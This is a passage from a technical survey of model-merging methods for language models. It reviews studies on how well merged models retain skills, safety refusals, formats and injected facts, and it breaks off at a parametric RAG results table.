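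Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Merge to Learn*, measured what happens to three behaviours, first one at a time and then together. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 275,000 general instructions, having first removed the science examples, many of the coding examples and the refusals so that the general model had room to improve. Separately, they fine-tuned the original Llama 2 on each of three specialised sets: 61,000 exercises in reading scientific papers, 66,000 dangerous prompts paired with refusals, and 157,000 coding problems. They then added each specialist's delta to the general model:

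$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{general}} + \omega\,\tau_{\text{skill}}$$

This method scales only the new delta and leaves the general model's training at full strength. In the results below, $\omega$ is the number of specialised examples divided by the number of general ones, a rule of thumb that gives about 0.22 for science, 0.24 for safety and 0.57 for coding. The comparison model is Llama 2 retrained on all the data at once.

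| Model | General | Science | Coding | Safety | Answers harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 49.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| + science | 50.3 | 34.8 | 36.1 | 50.9 | 98.0 |
| + safety | 50.3 | 25.6 | 36.9 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| + coding | 51.0 | 24.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 | 98.0 |
| + science and safety | 50.8 | 31.6 | 38.5 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| + science and coding | 51.3 | 32.1 | 45.5 | 49.5 | 98.4 |
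| + safety and coding | 52.1 | 18.8 | 45.2 | 85.0 | 92.4 |
| + all three | 51.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 | 84.0 | 93.2 |
| Retrained on everything | 50.1 | 39.2 | 57.9 | 95.0 | 37.2 |

The last column covers harmless prompts that look superficially like dangerous ones.

Morrison and colleagues don't score the specialists by themselves, so the closest measure of retention is the share of the retrained model's gain that a merge achieved. When each delta was merged alone, that share was 87% for safety, 61% for science and 45% for coding. Safety did best even though its delta was merged at less than a quarter of its strength. This fits the worked example in the previous section. Llama 2 can already write a refusal and only needs to become more likely to do so, whereas writing correct code requires more than that.

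The weaker effect of safety training in the merged model had an advantage. With the safety delta, the merged model answered 90% of the harmless prompts, while the retrained model answered only 37%. A disposition can vary in strength, and the best strength may be lower than the specialist's. Weakening a fact has no comparable benefit, because a model that has become slightly more likely to answer 6 bar but still answers 8 is wrong.

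The lower science score was partly due to the choice of coefficient, $\omega$. When Morrison and colleagues chose $\omega$ by testing on held-out science questions instead of using the rule, the merged model scored 38.2 on science, compared with 37.8 for the best model they retrained on general and science data, but its general score fell from 49.9 to 47.1.

### When several skills go in together

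With all three deltas merged, the merged model still achieved 75% of the retrained model's gain in safety and 38% in coding. The science score fell to 26.6, below the general model's score of 27.8 before any science training.

The pairwise merges show that the loss in science score came from the safety and coding deltas. The safety delta alone lowered the score by 2.2 points and the coding delta alone lowered it by 2.9, so together they might have lowered it by about 5. They lowered it by 9, to 18.8. Adding the science delta to that pair raised the score by 7.8 points, slightly more than the 7.0 it had added by itself, so it kept its full effect in the three-way merge. The loss is therefore due to interference rather than dilution, which is also Morrison and colleagues' diagnosis. Two methods designed to reduce interference, TIES and DARE, didn't help much, bringing the science score to 28.0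 and 24.7 respectively.

The effects on individual science tasks were also more uneven than the average suggests. On BioRED, which tests extraction of relations between biomedical entities, the three-way merge raised the score from 33.2 to 49.3, about three quarters of the way to the retrained model's 54.7. On DiSCoMaT, which tests extraction of material compositions from tables, it lowered the score from 22.8 to 14.4, while the retrained model reached 58.2. Both tests draw on scientific papers, and both specialised gains came from the same delta. A merged model with an average near the starting point may have learned most of one skill and lost part of another.

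### Skills that only one parent has

The three skills in that experiment differed in kind, coefficient and amount of training data, so it can't show whether sharing matters for skills as it did for the planted shortcuts and news passages in the previous section. A study of agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, offers better evidence. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged three agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: one for coding, one for using software tools and one for answering questions about very long documents (the "memory" agent). All three were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts instead of giving it answers to copy.

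This kind of training often leaves most weights largely unchanged. The coding agent differed noticeably from the base model in only 3.2% of its weights, the tool agent in 46.2% and the memory agent in 54.3%. The sets of changed weights also only partly overlapped. About 41% of the weights that changed in the tool agent, 48% in the memory agent and only 6% in the coding agent had not changed in either of the other two.

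Averaging three models cuts each of these unique changes to a third, for no obvious benefit, since the other agents have no changes there. Yuan and colleagues tested this by adding only one agent's unique changes to the base model. Performance improved substantially in that agent's own domain, with almost no harm elsewhere. When they scaled the same changes to a third, the improvement dropped sharply. Interference can't have caused the drop, because the test included no other agent's changes.

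Their remedy, called RAM, averages weights that two or more agents changed and leaves the unique changes at full size. A variant, RAM+, enlarges the unique changes by up to 20% to make up for what the averaging costs. From the scores in the paper, retention of each specialist's gain over the base model comes out as follows:

| Merging method | Coding | Tool use | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 116% | 60% | 62% |
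| TIES | 109% | 50% | 87% |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 105% | 104% | 82% |
| RAM | 114% | 104% | 87% |
| RAM+ | 124% | 103% | 104% |

The tool-use column leaves out two tests. Their scores move in steps of 1/16 and 1/24, which suggests they contain only 16 and 24 questions. Including them would lower task arithmetic's retention of tool use from 60% to 35%.

Coding survived every merging method in the table, and it was the only skill on which every agent had improved over the base model. The memory agent averaged 40.8 on the coding tests without any coding training, about the same as the coding specialist's 40.7. The tool agent reached 35.5, up from the base model's 32.3. On tool use and memory, only the specialist in each skill had gained much, and ordinary task arithmetic lost about two fifths of that gain. Coding, tool use and memory are all skills, so the difference in how well they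 survived can't be due to factual content.

Dilution doesn't fully explain these results. When Yuan and colleagues merged only the coding and tool agents, task arithmetic kept 39% of the tool agent's gain on the same two tests, less than it kept with three parents. If dilution were the only cause, it would have kept more with two. DARE's success with tool use is also surprising if dilution is the cause, because DARE leaves the average strength of a delta unchanged. Some of these differences may come from the choice of coefficients, or from interference that happens to help in one combination and hurt in another.

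### Why the headline figures are so high

Large merging projects give the impression that retention is much higher than 60%. Cohere reports that its six experts lost only 1.8% of their performance on average when merged. The great majority of scores stayed within 2.5% of the best expert's, and some improved. General abilities and answering from retrieved text survived best, and code worst. Large changes in how heavily each expert was weighted in the average moved the scores for a domain by only 2 or 3%.

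Like normalized accuracy, these percentages include whatever the starting model could already do, and Cohere doesn't give the starting scores needed to calculate retention. The experts also had a lot in common before the merge, since they all came from one instruction-following model and the second round started from the merged first round. Cohere then searched for good merge weights, and it used about 500 metrics to guide the model's development.

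On a common set of short Python problems, the code expert scored 87.0 and the released model 86.2. The gap was larger on translating programs from COBOL, an old business language that is much rarer in training data, where the expert scored 64.6 and the released model 55.7. This fits the idea that abilities close to those of the base model survive merging best. But it is only weak evidence, because the released model was also trained further after merging, and it beat the expert by 26.8 to 23.4 on one test of fixing bugs in real software.

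He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *MergeBench*. They used pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. From each version, they trained five specialists: instruction-following, mathematics, languages other than English, coding and safety. They merged each set of five using a range of methods. The table gives results for plain averaging and task arithmetic with a tuned coefficient. "Specialist skills" is the merged model's score as a percentage of the specialists' scores. "Other abilities" is its score on unrelated tests as a percentage of the base model's.

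| Base model | Specialist skills, averaging | Specialist skills, task arithmetic | Other abilities, averaging | Other abilities, task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.4 | 70.3 | 99.3 | 91.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 89.9 | 89.9 | 102.5 | 101.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0 | 72.9 | 97.3 | 88.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 94.4 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 68.5 |
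| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 88.6 | 90.0 | 85.6 | 91.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.4 | 91.1 | 79.5 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 98.3 | 104.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |

Instruction tuning made a big difference to the small models. With Llama-3.2-3B, plain averaging reached 57% of the specialists' scores when they were trained from the pretrained version and 94% when they were trained from the instruction-tuned one. He and colleagues suggest that the longer shared training keeps the specialists closer together, so that they merge more easily. That probably contributes, and the instruction-tuned model's higher starting point probably does too. It can already follow instructions, solve some of the mathematics and refuse dangerous requests before any specialist training. If it starts at 80% of the specialists' scores, for example, a merged score of 94% means that merging kept only 70% of the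 gain from specialist training.

The 57% figure comes from merging five ordinary skills, each added at a fifth of its strength. The true retention was probably lower, since the pretrained model's starting scores were not all zero. Larger models did better, though not uniformly. He and colleagues write that merging from the 8B and 9B pretrained models consistently recovers more than 90% of the specialists' performance, but in their full results for Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the nine methods recover between 78% and 85%.

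The two methods that passed 90% there are versions of Localize-and-Stitch, which finds the weights that matter most for each skill and adds only those parts of each delta to the base model. Like RAM, it avoids scaling down every change just because there are other parents. Training one model on all five skills together still generally worked better on those skills than merging.

### Merge coefficients and what the base model already knew

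The right half of the table shows how merging affected abilities that nobody was trying to change. The tests cover general knowledge, trivia, reading comprehension, questions about biomedical research and French-to-English translation. He and colleagues found that smaller coefficients preserve these abilities better because they keep the merged model closer to the base model.

Averaging five models is equivalent to task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.2, but task arithmetic usually did well on the specialist skills only with a larger coefficient. For all four pretrained models, the larger coefficient raised specialist scores and lowered scores on everything else. With Llama-3.2-3B, task arithmetic gained 16 points on the specialist skills and lost 9 on the other abilities. With the two larger instruction-tuned models, however, task arithmetic beat averaging on both the specialist skills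 and the other abilities.

Some of these tests measure recall of facts, such as history or geography, that Llama learned before fine-tuning. Those facts are stored in the base weights $\theta_0$, which every merge contains at full strength, so averaging can't dilute them. The deltas can still interfere with them, and they interfere more as the coefficient grows. But a new fact that only one parent has learned needs a large coefficient to survive at all. A company that merges its pump-manual model with four others therefore can't choose a coefficient that is safest for both the manual and everything the model learned before.

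He and colleagues chose their coefficients using tests related to the five skills, and tuning this way can lose such a fact without anyone noticing.

### Formats, tone and personality

Formats should be the easiest thing to keep, since the parent models usually share them and the base model can already produce them. Yuan and colleagues checked this with IFEval, which uses instructions a program can verify, such as a word limit. Under the more lenient scoring, every model merged from the Qwen agents followed at least as many instructions as the base model.

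A second set of agents, trained from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B for mathematics, search and tool use, gave a different result. The base model followed 69.9% of instructions and the three agents between 67.6% and 68.6%. Task arithmetic gave 68.8% and RAM 67.4%, but TIES and the two versions of DARE all fell to about 59%. None of the parents had lost anything like that much. Dilution can't be responsible, because the ability was in the base weights from the start, so the cause must be what these methods do to the deltas. (The TIES result may contain an error, since its score is slightly lower under lenient scoring than under strict scoring, which shouldn't be possible. DARE's scores fell sharply under both.)

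Small differences in format can also damage other abilities. Cohere found that experts sometimes "collided" because their shared examples followed slightly different styles or layouts. It concluded that keeping the experts consistent mattered more than making each one as good as possible. It also found that the candidates with the best reasoning scores sometimes made the merged model worse. The pump company's two parent models might therefore merge badly if they format part numbers differently, even if both recall the numbers correctly.

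Tone is harder to measure than format, and the best figures come from asking people which answers they prefer. Cohere had human annotators compare its model's answers with GPT-4o's, counting ties as half a win. The merged model won 43.2% of comparisons on general tasks and 30.0% on code. After a final stage of training on tone, style and human preferences, which Cohere calls polishing, these figures rose to 50.4% and 46.8%. Cohere meant polishing partly to repair damage from merging, but it also taught the model things the experts may never have learned, and the annotators judged accuracy as well as style. The improvement therefore doesn't measure how much of any expert's tone the merge had lost.

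*Personality Vector* (2025) uses merging to adjust the personality traits that a language model displays. Personality is a natural candidate for merging because it affects nearly every answer, as a readiness to refuse does, and because it comes in degrees. A model with half of a "cheerful" delta may still sound noticeably more cheerful. That would count as partial success on a rating scale, whereas exact-match scoring of facts gives no partial credit.

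Cohere also found that a small amount of further fine-tuning, at a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than usual, brought many scores back to the experts' level or higher. Cohere interprets this as a sign that merging had combined the abilities but left them slightly misaligned with one another. Such training could plausibly restore a format, because almost any well-formatted example teaches it, but it's less clear that it could restore a fact, such as a valve pressure, that none of the examples mentions.

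### Information that a merged model has but doesn't use

The idea that an ability can survive inside a merged model without showing in its answers has some independent support. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B with its mathematics version, and separately with its coding version. They tested the merged models on standard benchmarks of reasoning, science and mathematics. They also used probing, which means training a simple classifier to predict a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from the numbers in a model's last layer.

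On the benchmarks, most merged models scored between their two parents, but on hard mathematics problems they scored below both. The simplest methods worked best, with SLERP first, followed by plain averaging and task arithmetic. Models merged using TIES, or DARE with TIES, often scored below both parents.

In the probes, however, information about word forms and sentence structure was often easier to read from the merged models than from either parent, especially in the merges with the mathematics version. These two kinds of information correlated most strongly with benchmark scores, but the correlations were only 0.14 to 0.33. So a drop in a merged model's scores doesn't necessarily mean it contains less information. But the probes tested grammar, which all the parents handle well, so it would be a stretch to conclude that a merged model that answers 8 bar has 6 bar stored inside it.

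### Is the comparison with facts fair?

Skill merges have several advantages unrelated to the fact that they merge skills. One is that they combine few parents. Sigrist and Waldis merged two, Yuan and colleagues three, He and colleagues five, and Cohere six, whereas a company with one adapter per manual could easily have fifty. Merging more parents hurts skills too. In the image experiments in the previous section, task arithmetic performed worse than the base model once there were fourteen tasks.

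Language models show signs of the same trend. *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026) merged up to four adapters for the task of choosing a suitable AI model for a request. Accuracy fell as more adapters were merged, whether by averaging, TIES or DARE. The task is partly factual, because the adapters must name particular models.

Skill merges also tend to start from an instruction-tuned model, so the models being merged already answer in similar ways. Researchers can train the experts on overlapping data, choose coefficients that suit the skills being tested, and discard combinations that fail. A fair test of whether merging preserves facts would allow the same advantages, including a coefficient chosen to preserve them.

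The closest comparison between knowledge and skills comes from merging three models when only one has learned the item. In Zaman and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, the merged model kept 28% of the loss reduction on private news text. Task arithmetic on Yuan and colleagues' agents kept about 60% of the gains in tool use and memory. These results favour skills, but the comparison is loose. The first figure is based on the probability of a passage and the second on the share of tasks completed. The agents' base model was also far larger and more capable, and it could already do 61.5% of the tool-use tasks and 58.6% of the memory tasks, whereas GPT-2 did not already know the news passages.

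Better comparisons would put both kinds of content through the same procedure. *Will it Merge?* (2026) goes some way towards this by applying one merging algorithm both to adapters for whole tasks and to adapters for single facts. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) has another useful design, which varies the strength of an adapter without changing the number of parents:

$$\Delta W(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{adapter}} + \lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{other}}$$

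The method rescales the second adapter, layer by layer, to the same size as the first, so a given $\lambda$ means the same degree of mixing whatever the second adapter contains. It also measures scores relative to the base model's score, as measuring retention requires. Applying it to one adapter that holds a manual and another that holds an answer format would show which fades first. However, raising $\lambda$ adds more of the second adapter as it removes the first, so the experiment would also need a version that shrinks the first adapter without adding anything.

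## Experiments that merge adapters holding one fact each

In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim and colleagues trained a separate adapter on each of several hundred facts. Because no two adapters learned the same fact, overlap between them can't explain why some facts survived merging and others didn't. Some facts survived every merge with fifty other adapters, while others survived none. The best predictor they found was how close the base model had been to the right answer before adapter training.

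### From a missed question to an adapter

They started with 1,931 questions from PopQA, a benchmark of short questions about particular people, places and works. Their main base model, Llama-3.2-3B, answered 1,107 of them correctly without any training. For each of the 824 it missed, they trained a separate LoRA adapter on passages from the Wikipedia page about the question's subject. They kept only the 639 adapters (78%) with which the model preferred the right answer. Each adapter changes a single feed-forward matrix in a single layer, at rank 64. They also ran the experiment on Qwen-2.5-3B.

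The test has eight options, the right answer and seven answers to other PopQA questions, with near-duplicates of the right answer removed. Rahamim and colleagues first give the model four solved examples. They then calculate the average log-probability the model assigns to each option's tokens, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage, and count the option with the highest average as the model's choice.

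Choosing from a list of options is easier than answering freely. The wrong options come from unrelated questions, so some may be the wrong kind of answer, such as a city for a question about someone's job. An adapter could also pass by making the words in its passage more likely everywhere, without linking the answer to the right person. The test is still demanding in one respect, because the adapter is trained on encyclopedia text but has to answer a question, so completing a memorised sentence isn't enough.

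### The mergeability score

The score for an adapter with delta $\tau$ is the chance that its fact survives a merge with randomly chosen partners:

$$S(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\{\tau_j\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[f\big(\theta_0 + \mathcal{M}(\{\tau\}\cup\{\tau_j\});\,x,\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\{\tau_j\}$ is a set of partners drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $\mathcal{M}$ is the merging method, $x$ is the question and $y$ is the right answer. The function $f$ is 1 if the merged model picks $y$ and 0 otherwise. To estimate the score, Rahamim and colleagues drew fifty partners, merged all fifty-one adapters and asked the merged model the question. They did this five or ten times, with new partners each time. If the merged model picks the right answer in four merges out of five, the adapter's score is 0.8.

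The base model fails on all of these facts and each parent succeeds on its own fact, so the merged model's score on a fact is also that fact's retention. This avoids most of the problems with base scores described earlier, but guessing can still inflate the score. A merged model that picked options at random would score 12.5% on average.

With only five trials per fact, some facts would get extreme scores by luck. If all 639 facts had an even chance of surviving each merge, about 20 would survive all five and another 20 would survive none. Rahamim and colleagues compared their scores with the distribution they would expect if every fact had the same survival rate. The two differed clearly, so some facts are more robust than others.

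It is less certain that a fact survives merging because of its own adapter. If the base model ranked the right answer just below its top choice, the combined side effects of fifty other adapters could push it into first place. The scores can't distinguish this from retention of the injected fact. Merging the same fifty adapters without the fact's own adapter would distinguish the two. This test would matter most for the facts the base model nearly knew, which had the highest scores.

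### Which facts survived

For each fact, Rahamim and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities the base model gave to its top answer and to the right one. Facts with higher mergeability scores had smaller gaps. Their right answers also gained more probability during training, even though they needed less to become the top answer. Both results fit the linear margin example, in which a fact survives merging if training raises the right answer enough relative to the initial gap.

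Rahamim and colleagues ranked the eight options by their probability in the base model. The right answer generally ranked higher for facts with higher scores, except that it ranked lower again for facts that survived every merge, some of which started with the right answer far down the ranking.

The gap also differs somewhat from novelty. A large gap means that the model gives a particular wrong answer a much higher probability than the right one. If a pump never appeared in its training data, the model may instead spread its probability over many pressures, which leaves the right one only slightly behind the most likely. The result may therefore have more to do with correcting a wrong answer than with adding an entirely new fact. PopQA can't easily separate the two, because its subjects have Wikipedia pages that were probably in the base model's training data.

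Neither the difficulty of the passage nor the size of the update predicted much. In this table for Llama, perplexity measures how unlikely the passage was under the base model, and update size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the update's squared entries.

| Mergeability score | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the passage | 9.80 | 9.71 | 9.61 | 9.26 | 9.34 | 10.40 |
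| Length of the passage (tokens) | 704 | 649 | 568 | 766 | 560 | 696 |
| Size of the update | 14.9 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 14.7 | 15.3 |

The score had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the size (norm) of the update and 0.09 with the update's largest singular value, which measures its strength in its strongest direction. (The reported averages for the largest singular value, around 19, are higher than the norms, which is impossible for the same matrix. One of the two probably uses a different scale, which wouldn't affect the rank correlations.) However, all these adapters had the same rank and training schedule and nearly the same size, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of size.

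The link between the gap and survival held in most of the checks. It appeared in both Llama and Qwen, and was about as clear at rank 8 as at rank 64, but weaker at rank 256. It also held when Rahamim and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen's weights for each fact, whether they merged the results by TIES or by plain averaging.

### Whether the partners matter

Rahamim and colleagues merged adapters whose facts scored 1.0 with partners from each level of the scale. These facts survived at nearly the same rate whether the partners were robust or fragile, while the partners' own facts survived more often when their scores were higher. They conclude that mergeability is mainly a property of the adapter itself.

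That is well supported for the most robust facts, but it can't fully explain the scores of the rest. The repeated merges behind a score differ only in their partners, so a fact that scores 0.4 survived with some sets of partners and not with others. The number of partners also matters, since fewer facts scored zero and more had high scores with ten partners than with fifty.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, dispute the conclusion. They fine-tuned an image model on 20 tasks, merged all 190 possible pairs, and looked for properties that predicted how well a pair merged. The best predictors depended on the merging method. In the published version, which covers five methods, the five strongest predictors for one method overlapped with those for another by 64% on average. Small differences between the two models' gradients were the most consistent sign of a good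 merge. But none of the pairs held planted facts, and the study averaged the outcome over both tasks, so it can't show which model's learning survived the merge.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because random sets of fifty adapters have similar average effects, whereas a single partner can be unusually helpful or harmful. Rahamim and colleagues found a sign of this when they merged only about five adapters and the facts with the highest mergeability scores no longer did best. For a company merging two or three models, the choice of partner is therefore likely to matter more than it did in the main PopQA experiment.

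### Averaging against more elaborate methods

For most of these merges, Rahamim and colleagues used KnOTS, a method designed for LoRA adapters. It uses singular value decomposition to express all the deltas in a common set of directions before merging them. They also tried TIES and plain averaging on the Qwen adapters. Averaging left the most facts with a perfect score, and TIES left more facts at 0.8 or above than KnOTS did. Facts that scored well under KnOTS also tended to score well under the other two methods.

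Averaging did surprisingly well, given that with fifty-one adapters it keeps each delta at about 2% of its strength. One possible reason is that the adapters were very strong to begin with. Rahamim and colleagues trained them at a learning rate of 0.004 and concentrated the whole change in one matrix. With averaging, nearly every fact either survived in almost all merges or failed in almost all of them, regardless of which other adapters were included. That makes sense if averaging shrinks the other adapters' side effects to almost nothing.

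With averaged LoRA adapters, the link between the base model's gap and a fact's survival disappeared, which fits the linear picture badly. Rahamim and colleagues suggest that too few facts had intermediate scores to measure the link reliably. But nearly all the facts were at the two ends of the scale, and comparing those two groups should have revealed any strong effect.

A merging method can also fail because it doesn't match the way the facts were put into the weights. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) divided 5,000 knowledge edits to GPT-2 XL among ten parties. Knowledge editing calculates the weight change for a fact from a formula instead of training it. When all the edits were made in one place, 97.1% succeeded, but only 79.7% did when the parties' separate updates were merged with a rule designed for a different editing method. Each party's update includes a correction calculated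 from its own facts alone. Sugawara and Okada's rule closed most of the gap by undoing these corrections, adding up the results, and applying one correction for all the facts together.

Much of that loss was therefore avoidable, even though each item was a fact that only one party had. But avoiding it requires the parties to share statistics about their edits as well as their weights, and someone who downloads two finished adapters won't have those statistics.

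### The same test on whole tasks

Rahamim and colleagues then applied the mergeability score to skills. They used Lots-of-LoRAs, a public collection of adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct that each perform one language task, and selected 81 that were at least 99% accurate on their own task. They merged each one with ten randomly chosen adapters, repeated this five times, and averaged its accuracy on its task. Accuracy after merging was higher on tasks the base model already did well, and it dropped most on tasks the base model did badly. The trend was the same when they included less accurate adapters.

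This suggests that novelty to the base model makes skills fragile too, which would count against the idea that facts are a special case. But the measure would produce much the same trend even if novelty made no difference. Suppose every parent reaches 100% accuracy on its task and merging keeps half of each parent's gain. A task that starts at 20% in the base model ends up at 60% after merging, a loss of 40 points, while one that starts at 80% ends up at 90%, a loss of 10. To show that new skills are more fragile, the analysis would have to compare the share of the gain that survived. The PopQA half doesn't have this problem, because the base model scored zero on every fact.

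Update size also seemed to matter more for tasks than for facts. Adapters with scores below 0.2 had an average norm of 1.15, while the averages for the higher groups ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. But the two halves aren't suitable for comparing how well facts and skills survive, because the task adapters changed the attention matrices in many layers of a larger model and had ten partners instead of fifty.

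Rahamim and colleagues used the task result to design a weighted average that gives more weight to parents whose task the base model does badly. If the base model's accuracy on task $i$ is $\text{Acc}_i$, the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big[(1-\text{Acc}_i)/T\big]}{\sum_j \exp\big[(1-\text{Acc}_j)/T\big]}$$

where a smaller $T$ makes the weights more unequal. With $T = 0.5$, two tasks at 10% accuracy and two at 90% would get weights of about 0.42 and 0.08 each, instead of 0.25 all round. In a merge of two weak and two strong tasks, the weak ones kept more of their gains than under plain averaging. One of the strong tasks lost a little and the other lost nothing. Rahamim and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and four tasks are too few to estimate how large the gain would usually be.

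The method wouldn't have helped with the paper's own PopQA adapters. The base model's accuracy was zero on every fact, so the formula gives every adapter the same weight, which is plain averaging. The method could do harm in the pump example, where the base model answered 20% of the questions about the manual correctly and used the required format only 5% of the time. With $T = 0.5$, the formula would give the format adapter 57% of the weight and the manual adapter 43%, although the format is much easier to preserve. A better weighting would use how far the right answer scores below the highest-scoring wrong answer.

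### Long training and memorised examples

Training the parent for longer may not stop merging from weakening a fact. It didn't help Zaman and colleagues' GPT-2 copies, and Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) found in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that it can make merging worse. They trained sets of parents for between 2 and 2,048 steps and merged each set, choosing new merge coefficients for each. The parents covered eight image-classification tasks or seven language tasks.

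The table shows average accuracy on the language tasks, with T5-Base as the base model. In the last two rows, training ended when accuracy on held-out examples stopped improving, and the final row allowed less time without improvement before stopping.

| Training of the parents | Average steps | Parents | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 2,048 | 82.0 | 65.0 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
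| Early stopping | 485 | 82.3 | 63.4 | 75.0 | 76.9 |
| Earlier stopping | 269 | 81.3 | 62.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |

Early stopping helped task arithmetic and TIES by four or five points but slightly hurt plain averaging. Long training did more harm with LoRA adapters on the image tasks, where TIES fell from 66.9% when the parents were trained for 128 steps to 50.7% when they were trained for 2,048. Higher LoRA ranks reduced this harm.

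To explain this, Horoi and colleagues ranked the training images by difficulty, measured by how far the model's predictions were from the correct labels early in training. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the images accounted for more than half of the remaining loss. Horoi and colleagues then trained 40 models per dataset, leaving out a different random selection of images each time, and calculated a memorisation score for each image $x$:

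$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[c(x) \mid x \text{ in training}] - \mathbb{E}[c(x) \mid x \text{ left out}]$$

where $c(x)$ is the model's confidence in the correct label. For easy images the score never rose above 0.01, because other images taught the model the same thing. For the hardest it rose from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048.

Merging mostly undid this late learning. More than half of the images that a parent model classified correctly but the merged model got wrong came from the hardest 30%, so a hard image was more than twice as likely as an easier one to be forgotten.

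Horoi and colleagues blame interference, but their direct evidence for it is modest. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the share of weights on which two deltas had opposite signs rose only from 7.8% to 8.0%. The measure that grew most, by a factor of about six, is essentially the average squared size of the changes, so it would grow even if the deltas didn't conflict. Dilution would also affect hard images first, since the parent usually gets them right by a smaller margin.

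Horoi and colleagues removed the hardest 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of images before training the parent models, and merging worked worse each time than with the full data. So memorising the hard images taught the parent models something that helped with new images.

### What early stopping would cost a fact

The memorisation score expresses the deletion test from the first section as a number. A new fact such as the valve pressure could score close to 1, more than twice the average for the hardest images, because the model can learn it only from its own line in the manual. If merging tends to lose whatever a parent had to memorise, new facts should be among the first things lost.

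The analogy has limits. A hard image may have a wrong label or look like a member of another class, so learning it conflicts with what the model learns from the other images, whereas the valve pressure needn't contradict anything else in the manual. A classifier can also sometimes do without a hard image, but the model won't know the valve pressure if it is left out of training.

Early stopping has a similar drawback, because new facts take longer to learn than most other things. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the identifier codes of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They counted a code as half-known if the base model produced it at least once in 50 sampled attempts. Half-known codes took an average of 2.9 passes through the training data to learn, and the others took 11.4. Even at its fastest,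 the model learned fewer than 10% of the others per pass, so stopping after three passes would have left at least 70% of them unlearned. Early stopping would mainly lose the new facts, which are the reason for training on a manual.

Stopping very early could be worse than not training at all. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning on facts about new individuals damaged what the model knew about the old ones within the first few hundred steps, when it had learned very little about the new ones. The model learned the new facts only after much longer training. Mixing in examples about the old individuals reduced the damage.

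Models need far less training to learn a format than to learn new facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't. The model learned the question-and-answer format in the first one or two passes, and most of the new facts only after that. It learned the format but only 1% of the new facts when they trained just the attention layers, compared with 94% of the facts when they trained just the feed-forward layers.

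These results suggest that the pump company could stop training the format parent after a pass or two, perhaps training only its attention layers, and keep training the manual parent until it gives the correct pressures. The shorter training should at least reduce how much the format parent's delta interferes with the manual's facts.

The usual early-stopping rule, which ends training when accuracy on held-out questions stops improving, would be a poor guide for the manual parent, because learning one valve pressure doesn't reveal another. After Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the same model on 400 codes from a second medical list, it picked up only 5.8% of the codes they had held back. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on held-out questions about facts the model already knew peaked at 93% within the first two passes, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts.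 Keeping the checkpoint with the best held-out score would have meant choosing the model just before it learned most of them. To decide when the manual parent is ready, the company would have to test it on the same facts it is being trained on, preferably in new wording.

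## Merging adapters that each store a document

A more practical plan than storing a single fact in an adapter is to train one adapter per document, keep them all on disk, and merge the few relevant to each question when it is asked. The pump company could train an adapter for each manual and add one for each new pump. Such an adapter holds many facts, but it also learns patterns from the form of its training examples, and these patterns make it easy to overestimate how many of the facts survive a merge.

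### Parametric RAG

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to give a model new documents. A search system finds the passages that best match a question and puts their text into the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Su, Yan and colleagues (2025) replaced the text with adapters. For each Wikipedia passage, they had the language model write a paraphrase and three questions with answers, then trained a rank-2 LoRA adapter on the result for one pass. With Llama-3-8B, each adapter is 4.7 megabytes. For each question, the search system picks three passages and the model receives the sum of their adapters, which is task arithmetic with every merge coefficient at 1.

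The table shows Llama-3-8B's F1 scores on four sets of questions. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| Test | Text in the prompt | Merged adapters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.7 | 39.3 | 42.6 |
| HotpotQA | 22.8 | 35.6 | 45.6 |
| PopQA | 16.1 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 35.5 | 45.4 | 47.3 |

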